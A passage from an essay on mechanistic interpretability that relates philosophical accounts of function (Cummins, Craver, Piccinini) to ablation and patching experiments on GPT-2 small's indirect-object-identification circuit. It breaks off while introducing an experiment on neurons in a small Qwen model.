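# Ablation and functional analysis: how interpretability experiments ascribe functions to neural network components

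## Background: the parts of a language model and the claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks and how they produce the networks' behaviour. Many of its published results are claims about function, such as that one part of a language model copies names or that another stores a fact about Paris. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the whole field as describing the function of a network's components. Researchers usually support a claim about a part's function by disabling or overwriting the part and measuring the change in the model's output. Philosophers of science have long disputed what it takes for a part to have a function, and their dispute bears directly on how much such an experiment can show.

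A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task in which the model must predict who receives something. The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, since John is the one giving. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task and studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The test sentences were made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

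### From tokens to scores

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It takes in a series of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. (Every name in the IOI sentences is a single token.) It outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers that token to come next.

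Between the tokens and the logits, everything is a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length. The model holds one vector for each position in the text. That vector starts out as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the text, and then goes through a series of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part followed by a part called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. The vector at the end is therefore a plain sum,

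$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In their vocabulary, now common in the field, a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes to" it when it adds its output. A component can use what another wrote many layers earlier, because whatever enters the sum stays in it unless something later cancels it. One component's contribution also has a clear meaning, because it is a separate term in the sum. A network that simply passed each layer's output on to the next would have no such term.

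The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and so 144 in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. In IOI, the model has to produce "Mary" after the final "to", but the name appears near the beginning of the sentence. Without attention, the scores after "to" could depend only on the word "to" and its place in the text, so at least one head has to move information from earlier in the sentence to that position.

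How a head does this takes one more formula. If $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$, the head adds to the stream at position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W x_s.$$

The weights $A_{t,s}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each $t$, and the head computes them afresh for every text. When $A_{t,s}$ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from $t$ to $s$. The matrix $W$ is fixed after training and determines what the head takes from the stream at $s$ and in what form it adds this at $t$. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head takes information from is separable from what it does with that information. A researcher who says that a head copies names is therefore making one claim about its attention weights and another about its matrix, and can check each separately.

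An MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream's vector. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of those numbers and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result, a single number called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the MLP adds that neuron's fixed vector to the stream. In the usual account, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. A "component" is any unit that an analysis treats as a part, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

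Before computing the logits, the model normalises the final vector by subtracting the average of the vector's entries and dividing by a measure of their spread. It does something similar before the attention part and the MLP in every layer. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised final vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

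Without the division, each component would contribute a fixed amount to the score for "Mary", which one could subtract. With it, each component's share depends on the others. Suppose one head contributes 6 towards "Mary" over "John", everything else together contributes 2, and the spread is 2. The lead for "Mary" is then (6 + 2)/2 = 4, of which the head's share appears to be 6/2 = 3. Deleting the head's output leaves less in the stream, so the spread may fall, say to 1, and the lead becomes 2/1 = 2. The deletion therefore lowers the lead by 2, although the head's share appeared to be 3.

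Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, arguing that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a varying scale factor. Barez and colleagues also leave it out, and state that this requires the input to stay fixed. The simplification is sensible for describing a model that is left unaltered, but less reliable when an experiment deliberately changes what is in the residual stream.

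Researchers studying IOI usually track the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a logit difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and in a sentence with exactly that difference "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference compares only the two names. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name.

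### What researchers claim and how they test it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. An ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or an unrelated value to remove its contribution. A patch replaces the output with the same component's output on another, chosen input to test what information it carries.

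Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare ablation to the way neuroscientists learn from brain lesions. In their example of patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the output of every component. The researcher then runs the model on the same text with "Germany" in place of "France" and overwrites one component's output with its stored value. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

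Wang and colleagues propose a circuit for IOI that contains 26 of the 144 heads. They say these heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They sort the heads into seven classes and name each class after its claimed function. At the second "John", the "duplicate token heads" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before. At the final "to", the "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for the subject, John) use that signal to steer the attention of later heads away from both occurrences of "John". The "name mover heads" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

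GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers make similar claims about much larger models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, discusses a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Given a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model answers "Scar". With 18 neurons that Goodfire calls a "Lion King" group removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, but notes that it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons were needed or whether a different set could have produced the same change.

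The label is also a weaker claim than "name mover", because it gives the subject matter the neurons relate to but no operation they perform on it. Barez and colleagues offer an intermediate example, "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris", and warn that such a finding can be correct about one causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### Two questions about function

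A heart circulates the blood and also makes a thumping sound, but hardly anyone would call the sound its function. One possible reason is that pumping contributes to the body's ability to transport food, oxygen and wastes. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, understands function in this way, as a capacity of a part that helps to explain a capacity of the system containing it. Another possible reason, roughly the one given by selected-effect theories, is that pumping explains why the heart is there at all, since animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The two answers coincide for hearts, though they address different questions. They differ for a block of stone that Cummins imagines falling from a ruined building, lodging in a mosaic, and serving the local people as a sundial for centuries. People use its shadow to tell the time, but that use does not explain why the stone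 is there.

Both questions arise for an attention head. We can ask what head 9.9, a name mover, contributes to GPT-2 small's ability to complete IOI sentences, and why training, which adjusted the model's weights step by step to improve its predictions, produced a head that does this. Wang and colleagues mostly pursue the first question, but they come close to the second when they discuss heads that push the output *away* from the right name. They speculate that these heads help the model to hedge, so that it avoids a heavy penalty when it is wrong. If so, this benefit could explain why training produced them. An ablation on the finished model could show that the heads have this effect, but not that the effect is why they exist.

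Ablating a head also does not by itself show what the head contributes. If the logit difference falls when a researcher removes a head, the output depended on that head, but the head may have been copying the name or supplying a constant signal that later layers need whatever the names are. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find this gap across the field, where interventions have shown that a component is causally relevant without identifying its computational role. So when a researcher writes that a head copies names to the output, is the claim about what the head contributes or about why it is there, and do the experiments support that claim?

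## What Cummins's definition asks of a claim about a component

Cummins developed his account in opposition to two assumptions that he thought nearly every philosopher then writing about function shared. The first is that scientists ascribe a function to a part to explain why the part is there. The second is that a part performs its function by having effects that help the system containing it do something or stay in some condition. Together, these assumptions lead to the familiar explanation that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood.

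The trouble with this explanation is partly logical. Suppose that an animal is in working order, that it can be so only if its blood circulates, and that a heart would make the blood circulate. It doesn't follow that the animal has a heart, because something else could be doing the job. The premise that *only* a heart could do it would make the argument valid, but that premise is false, since surgeons have put artificial pumps into vertebrates. (A spare kidney makes the same trouble, which matters for redundant components.)

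Even a valid argument would not explain the heart's presence. One can deduce the height of a building from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Cummins thinks that philosophers have confused an inference with an explanation here. If a plant photosynthesises, we may infer that it contains chlorophyll, because our best explanation of photosynthesis involves chlorophyll. The inference goes from the capacity to the part, and the explanation goes from the part to the capacity. Work on IOI has the same shape. If GPT-2 small drops the repeated name, something in it must register the repetition, which is a good reason to go looking for duplicate token heads. Once found, the heads help to explain how the model completes the sentence, but not why the model has them. (Cummins denies that natural selection closes this gap for organisms, a claim that bears on what training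 could do for networks.)

The assumption about helpful effects fails because too many effects qualify. A beating heart keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and so contributes to one of its conditions. To exclude such cases, one has to say which activities of the whole system count. "Proper working order" is an obvious candidate, but a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions, so this explains function by function. Contribution to the survival of the species does better in biology. Still, if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, enabling flight would remain a function of their wings, because flight would still need explaining by what wings, muscles and bones do. (Cummins calls all theories of this type "selected-effects" theories, because they select some effects as functions. The phrase now usually refers to a history of selection.)

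### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

Cummins's alternative starts from dispositions. A disposition is a regularity that links triggering conditions to a manifestation. For example, sugar is soluble in water, which means it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Ascribing a function to a part always involves ascribing a disposition to it. Cummins mostly uses "capacity" for a disposition that is something a system can do.

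Some dispositions can be explained by general laws, an approach Cummins calls the subsumption strategy. His example is the tendency of certain objects to rise in water. Such an object is less dense than water, and by Archimedes' principle the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. That force exceeds the object's weight, so the object rises. The explanation needs only one fact about the object and a general law. It doesn't mention parts working together, and we aren't tempted to talk about functions.

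The analytical strategy applies to capacities that depend on organisation. It breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities, of the system or of its parts, such that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. Cummins calls this organisation "programmed", meaning that it could be written down as a program or a flow chart. An assembly line can make its product because each worker or machine can perform a certain task, and performing these tasks in a certain order results in the product. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them we cite to explain what the line can do. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be his function with respect to another.

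The strategies fit together because an analysis can continue until the capacities it cites are simple enough to fall under laws. An analysis of a transformer reaches this point quickly. A head's output to the residual stream can be calculated from its weights and input, so arithmetic can play the part that physical law plays for the floating object. The difficulty is at higher levels of analysis, in deciding which of the many true arithmetical descriptions belong in an explanation of what the model can do.

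Cummins builds the strategy into a definition with five terms: a system $s$, a component $x$, a target capacity $\psi$, a component capacity $\phi$, and an analysis $A$. The component $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in $s$, relative to the analysis $A$ of the capacity of $s$ to $\psi$, if and only if

- $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$, and
- $A$ "appropriately and adequately" accounts for the capacity of $s$ to $\psi$, in part by citing the capacity of $x$ to $\phi$ in $s$.

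The definition also presupposes that $s$ can $\psi$, since otherwise there would be nothing to account for. It does not require that $x$ be necessary for $\psi$-ing, that $x$ do nothing else, or that $\phi$-ing explain why $x$ exists.

### A name mover in the definition's terms

The full claim behind "Head 9.9 is a name mover" is about a head, a model, a task and an explanation. Wang and colleagues give separate evidence for each part.

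| Term | In the case of head 9.9 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System $s$ | GPT-2 small with its trained weights | None needed |
| Target capacity $\psi$ | Scoring the name that occurs once above the repeated name, in sentences from the 15 templates | Average logit difference of 3.56, and the right name ahead in 99.3% of sentences |
| Component $x$ | Head 9.9 at the final "to" | Its direct effect on the logit difference |
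| Component capacity $\phi$ | Copying the name it attends to into the output | Attention weights, the direction of the head's output, and a "copy score" |
| Analysis $A$ | Find the names, remove the repeated one, output the rest, with 26 heads in seven classes doing the work | Performance of these heads when averages replace the outputs of the others |

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the entry for $x$ is a head at a particular position in the text, which is narrower than the usual way of talking suggests. Each head runs at every position, and the circuit includes 26 heads but only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The claim therefore doesn't cover what head 9.9 does at the word "store".

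Several tests of the heads' attention and matrices provide evidence for $\phi$. On IOI sentences, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. In 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. To compute the copy score, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name, multiplied it by the head's matrix as though the head were attending to nothing else, and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the same name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

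These tests suit the definition well, though each leaves something open. Wang and colleagues computed the copy score from the stream after the first MLP, but the stream that head 9.9 reads in the running model has been through nine layers. The score therefore shows that the head's matrix can copy names from a simplified input, while the definition is about what the head can do *in* $s$. The correlation fills part of this gap because it comes from the running model. The copy test also used only name tokens, so it can't distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies any word. Wang and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that these heads copy whatever they attend to. If so, "name mover" describes what the head does on sentences where it attends to names.

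Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, points to an ambiguity in Cummins that makes such labels easy to misread. The heart can be described as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood through the circulatory system, or distributing oxygen and calories to the body. The heart contracts by itself, but the other descriptions involve things outside it, distributing oxygen most of all. Craver calls the first kind of description isolated and the others contextual, and notes that Cummins leaves it unclear whether the function is the isolated capacity or the role it plays. For head 9.9, "copies the token it attends to" is close to an isolated description, while "outputs the indirect object" is contextual, since it is true only because other heads have directed its attention to "Mary". Someone who reads the contextual label as an isolated description will expect the head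 to find indirect objects unaided, which the evidence doesn't support.

Treating $\phi$ as a disposition also fits the recommendation by Sharkey and colleagues, who prefer to describe both what causes a component to activate and what happens afterwards. A disposition by definition has both a trigger and a manifestation. A researcher who has collected the texts that most strongly activate a neuron knows something about the trigger, though only by correlation, as they warn, and nothing yet about the manifestation. An ablation doesn't show under what conditions the component acts.

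Something can have the capacity to pump without functioning as a pump. Similarly, a head with a perfect copy score that never attended to names at the final position would be able to copy names but would have no role in IOI. The definition therefore needs $A$, and a claim about the head's function needs evidence about the circuit as well as the head.

The definition depends heavily on the words "appropriately and adequately", but Cummins sets no threshold for either. He treats appropriateness as a matter of degree, depending on how much simpler the cited capacities are than the target and how much the organisation contributes. As for adequacy, the IOI analysis covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but could not do it at all when they knocked out every MLP after the first. They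 left the MLPs' role for later work, so their analysis treats the MLPs as background, much as an account of the assembly line might leave out the power supply. Leaving out the power supply can be reasonable because it doesn't assemble anything, but nobody had shown that the MLPs do none of the work of the task. The claim about head 9.9 is relative to this partial analysis. It could still hold if MLPs turned out to do part of the work, provided that the fuller analysis still cites the head's copying.

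### How the choice of task and measure changes the claim

In practice, researchers argue less for the target capacity than for any other part of the definition, because they simply choose it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) presents a system that automates circuit analysis. A researcher supplies a task, 20 prompts and a list of components, and AI agents return a "task-specific functional description" of each component, which a language model then sorts into groups. The descriptions are therefore relative to a task the researcher chose, as Cummins's definition requires.

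The workflow in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has a different order. An AI agent observes a component in an already localised circuit, proposes a role, tests the proposal, and assigns the component a tag from a fixed list. It describes the task that the model is performing only after it has done this for every component. This order guards against reading the expected answer into each component. But the tags still depend on whatever behaviour guided the choice of components and test inputs, because a component's role is always a role in some behaviour. If the final description of the task differs from what the researcher had in mind, the tags need checking again.

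Wang and colleagues describe the IOI task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, but their procedure for solving it outputs the name that isn't repeated. On their templates the two always agree, because the subject is always the name that occurs twice. They differ in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary smiled and John gave a drink to". A reader would still say "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so a procedure that removes repeated names has none left. Whatever GPT-2 small does with this sentence, tests on the 15 templates cannot show whether it identifies indirect objects or merely unrepeated names. The evidence therefore supports a function claim relative to the narrower capacity of identifying unrepeated names.

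Which capacity is being analyzed also depends on the measure. The 99.3% and the right name's average probability of 49% describe the same outputs, but the first measures the capacity to choose between two names and the second measures the capacity to predict the right word.

A component can contribute to predicting "Mary" without contributing to the choice between "Mary" and "John". Suppose that "Mary" has a probability of 49% and a logit 3.56 above that of "John". The probability of "John" is then about 1.4%, and other words share the rest. Suppose also that one head adds 1 to the logits of both names and changes nothing else. Removing this contribution leaves the logit difference at 3.56 but lowers the probability of "Mary" to about 26%. The head therefore has an important function relative to predicting "Mary", perhaps signalling that a name comes next, but none relative to choosing between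 the names. A researcher who ranks heads by their effect on the logit difference will miss this head. It is right to leave it out as long as the resulting circuit is not presented as an account of how the model comes to say "Mary".

The 99.3% figure is yet another target for explanation. A component that adds half a unit to the lead in every sentence contributes to the average of 3.56, but it decides the answer only in the few sentences where the lead is smaller than half a unit. The negative name movers, which push the output away from the right name, are needed to explain why the model prefers "Mary" by 3.56 and not by more, but not to explain how it manages to prefer "Mary". If these heads do help the model to hedge, they also contribute to its capacity to avoid heavily penalized errors.

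Once a researcher has fixed the inputs and the measure, it is a matter of fact whether the model has the capacity and whether a given head helps to explain it, so function claims are not arbitrary. Two researchers who use different measures may disagree about whether a head "has a function" while agreeing about the network itself.

### Functional analysis or mechanism?

Several philosophers who write about interpretability place it in another tradition, mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the set of parts whose organised activities produce it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say that this is what makes the field "mechanistic". Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms.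 They recommend decomposition, which breaks a phenomenon down into sub-functions; localisation, which assigns each sub-function to a part; and recomposition, which rebuilds the system from what researchers have learnt.

Their main example is a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The team tested the supposed curve detectors on synthetic images to rule out that they were responding to a few particular curved objects, and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand according to the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did.

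Decomposition, so described, is the same as Cummins's analytical strategy. Recomposition is a good way to test the adequacy condition, because if someone builds only what the analysis describes and the capacity reappears, the capacity does not depend on anything the analysis left out. So the mechanistic reading keeps the definition and adds a commitment to locating the sub-functions and saying how the parts are organised.

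Craver keeps Cummins's definition and objects only that Cummins says too little about organisation. He adds William Wimsatt's tests for whether something is a mere aggregate. Rearranging or exchanging portions of the gin in a glass doesn't change its total volume. But the heart can't be exchanged for a kidney, because its contribution depends on its place between particular vessels and on the timing of its beats. Craver concludes that specifying a part's role means showing how it fits into this active, spatial and temporal organisation, and that being in the right place at the right time is therefore evidence for the role.

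By these tests the IOI circuit is partly an aggregate. The name movers' outputs add up in the residual stream, and the order of addition makes no difference if we ignore normalisation. The organised part is how the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention. An S-inhibition head can affect what head 9.9 attends to only if it sits in an earlier layer and writes at the final position, where head 9.9 forms its query. Both conditions are easy to check, and a proposed S-inhibition head that fails either one can be ruled out without ablating it.

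How well the word "mechanism" fits a neural network depends on how strictly one defines it. The parts in standard biological examples have sizes, shapes and locations, but an attention head has none of these in any sense that matters to what it does. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, admits that it may be unclear how network structures count as the entities of a mechanism, and assumes that they are abstractions of parts that ultimately belong to the hardware. Williams and colleagues observe that much of the dispute about mechanisms depends on how broadly one defines them. They also hold that a network has no single true decomposition, and that the best one depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. A mechanist who agrees with them accepts Cummins's view that functions are relative to an analysis. On this broad definition, the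 mechanist's account of a claim like "head 9.9 copies names" differs very little from Cummins's.

### The mechanism-sketch argument

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver defend a stronger thesis. According to *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short online statement of their argument, a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, and becomes a full one when someone fills in the missing parts. If they are right, functional analysis is not enough by itself. They are arguing against the view that psychologists can explain a mental capacity without waiting for neuroscience. The counterpart in a language model would be an explanation that gives the steps of a procedure without naming any heads, such as "The model finds the repeated name, removes it and outputs the other." This would be a sketch, and naming the 26 heads would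 begin to fill it in.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning with few assumptions about explanation. Two explanations belong to the same kind if they represent the same kind of dependence. Functional analyses represent what happens in a system, while mechanistic explanations also represent the things it happens to. Since nothing happens without something for it to happen to, a functional analysis represents the same thing as a mechanistic explanation, but incompletely.

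Weiskopf (2020), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, rejects the conclusion. He grants that most psychological models are sketchy, but thinks psychologists can often improve them with more psychology, by spelling out what a memory store holds or which process controls it. A model can be complete without saying where its parts are. Economists explain what central banks do through their interactions with markets and commercial banks, and it hardly makes sense to ask where in space a market is. Likewise, the functional distinction between beliefs and desires would be the same whether they occupied separate stores in the brain or shared one store with different tags.

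Piccinini and Craver can answer that a part need not be compact, and they allow for components too diffuse to describe neatly. Weiskopf replies that "mechanism" then covers every complex physical system, so calling an explanation mechanistic no longer tells us much about it. This seems right, and it applies especially to networks, because the same broad notion of a part lets attention heads count as parts of a mechanism. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* also objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what they should be. Someone could make the same mistake in interpretability by concluding that a procedure explained nothing until researchers found the heads behind it, just because they ought to look for those heads.

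Rumana agrees with Piccinini and Craver, but only about explanations of single events that aim to cover everything that made a difference. For explanations of general types of behaviour, and for those that answer "why this rather than that?", Rumana concedes that functional information can be enough. An explanation of the logit difference is of the latter kind, because the logit difference compares "Mary" with "John". "Because John is the repeated name" may explain why the model prefers "Mary" without mentioning any head. The concession about general types of behaviour is harder to apply here, because it rests on the possibility that different systems do the same thing with different parts, and GPT-2 small has the same weights for every sentence. It is more relevant to claims that cover several models.

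Rumana also gives another reason to keep functional analysis separate. Psychologists build their analyses around tasks, and if a task is independent of whatever performs it, it sets a standard for right and wrong responses that no description of the mechanism contains. IOI fits this well because English grammar makes "Mary" the right answer, and the logit difference is defined using that judgement. One could know every weight in GPT-2 small and still not know that a high score for "Mary" was a success. A mechanist can reply that the task only picks out the phenomenon, and Craver says that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something one wants to understand. On either view, someone has to state the task before assigning the functions.

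### What each view would require of a researcher

Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-2 small solves IOI by removing repeated names, but says nothing about components. If Weiskopf is right, this could become a complete explanation without any reference to heads. The researcher would make the procedure more exact by finding out what happens with three names or with two repeated ones, and would test it on new sentences. Evidence from inside the model would be welcome but would count no more than other evidence. If Piccinini and Craver are right, the explanation is incomplete until the researcher identifies what carries out each step, even if it makes good predictions on new sentences.

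Suppose a second model follows the same procedure with quite different heads. On the autonomous view, one explanation covers both models, and the difference in heads is a detail of implementation. On the sketch view, the models share an outline but have different mechanisms, so each needs its own investigation. A researcher who found a small model's procedure in a large one could use it to predict which sentences the large model completes correctly, but not which of its components to ablate.

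The views also differ on how to treat a failed search. If no identifiable group of components removes the repeated name, because hundreds of heads and MLPs each contribute a little, a strict mechanist has to call the explanation unfinished or give up that step. An advocate of autonomy can keep the step if the model behaves as the procedure predicts, including when experimenters change the text.

Most of this disagreement disappears when the claim is about a named component. Anyone who says that head 9.9 copies names has already said where the copying happens. On either view, they must also show that the head can copy names in the running model and that this capacity helps explain why the model chooses "Mary". The views differ on what remains to be done after that. A mechanist will want to know how the head's weights produce the copying and what the MLPs contribute, but the explanation may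 already be complete for someone who only wanted to know how the model chooses between two names.

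## Removing a component and choosing what replaces it

The most direct way to find out whether head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small choose between two names is to remove the head and see how well the model still chooses. The researcher first runs the unaltered model on a sentence (the clean run) and records the logit difference. The researcher then picks a replacement for the head's output, a vector of the same length, and runs the model on the same sentence again, adding the replacement to the residual stream where the head would have added its output. The model recomputes everything after that point. Finally, the researcher compares the two logit differences.

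Write $m(x)$ for the logit difference on sentence $x$ in the clean run, and $m(x;\, C \leftarrow a)$ for the logit difference when the vector $a$ replaces the output of component $C$. The total effect of the ablation is

$$\mathrm{TE}(C, x) = m(x) - m(x;\, C \leftarrow a).$$

If the lead for "Mary" is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.5 after the replacement, the total effect is 1. A negative value means that the replacement increased the lead. The effect is "total" because the outputs of later layers can change in response to the replacement, so it includes both what the component adds directly to the scores and its influence through other components. Researchers usually average it over many sentences.

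No choice of the replacement value $a$ in the formula is neutral. Later layers always receive some vector, and a vector of zeros is still a specific input.

### Four replacements

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | What the researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How the model performs if the component writes nothing |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of reference texts | How it performs if the component writes the same typical thing whatever the text |
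| Resample | The component's output on another text, drawn at random | How it performs if the component responds to the wrong text |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage | How well it could perform if the component gave no information about the text |

Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on IOI and got noisy results. They suspect that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed background, which zeroing removes along with the information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a method that cuts a model down to the components a task needs. With zero ablation, the method had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

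Mean ablation preserves what a component's outputs have in common across inputs. A name mover head's average output, for example, still indicates that a name is coming, but no longer which name. However, this average blends the outputs for names such as "Mary", "Tom" and "Alice", and the head may never produce such a blend.

Resampling avoids this by using an output the component produced on other text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, run the model on unrelated text, store one head's output, and substitute it for that head's output in the run on the original text. However, the substituted output may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed.

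Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model may treat the sentence as a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and that they haven't learned to handle. Someone who wants to know what a component contributes is interested in deletion, but every ablation measures the two effects together.

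Their optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as small as possible. They measure the damage by a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model $M$, and choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, C \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big).$$

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Since $a^*$ gives later layers no information about the particular sentence, Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from other replacements to spoofing.

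Li and Janson tested attention heads and MLPs on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zeroing didn't come from losing the component's information. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, the component's output on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

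Optimal ablation has two limitations. First, its definition doesn't restrict $a^*$ to the range of values that the component actually produces, so the search may find a vector that helps preserve the model's behavior in a way the component never did. Second, the loss compares the ablated model with the intact one rather than with the right answers, so an ablation that made the model better at IOI would count as damage. This loss is reasonable for explaining what the model does, but a researcher who wants to explain why it succeeds also needs the logit difference.

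### Why the IOI averages come from sentences with three names

In their own ablations, Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences other than IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so a duplicate token head that signals the repetition gives much the same signal in all of them, and an average over them would contain that signal. If this average replaced the head's output, later heads would still receive the information that a name had occurred twice. The ablation might then show almost no effect, even if the model's whole procedure depended on that information.

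They therefore took the same templates and filled the name slots with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these prompts and there is no single right answer, so the average contains no information about repetition. The prompts keep the original grammar, and to preserve it in the average, they averaged separately within each template. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and averaging across templates would have mixed the two.

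The ablation removes what distinguishes a sentence with a repeated name from one with three different names, and as little else as possible. Ablating a head that supplied only grammatical information would have no effect. This choice concerns the target capacity as much as the technique, because it treats parsing the sentence as background and ruling out the repeated name as the thing to explain. Optimal ablation over ordinary IOI sentences would change that choice without anyone intending it, because the least harmful constant may be one that signals a repetition. A duplicate token head would then seem to matter less than it does.

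### Outside the model's normal range

Even when the replacement is a real output, the ablated model as a whole may be in a state that never occurred in training. One measurable effect is on the number by which the model divides its final vector during normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head made the largest direct contribution to the right answer. The divisor fell in 91% of these cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zeroing.

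For another head, in the model's last layer, only normalisation could change in response to the ablation. Zeroing this head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.3 of it. Removing that contribution leaves 9.7, but if the normalisation divisor falls enough to scale everything up by 5%, the result is about 10.19. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the head had been lowering that logit.

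The numbers from an ablation are correct measurements of the altered model. The problem is treating them as measurements of what the component was doing in the unaltered model.

### Twelve neurons that matter for the wrong reason

Yavuz gives an unusually clear case of two replacements leading to opposite conclusions. The experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one. Yavuz intervened on 12 neurons from two layers, always at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Six of the neurons had the largest effects when zeroed one at a time, and Yavuz picked the other six with a gradient-based estimate that takes less computation.

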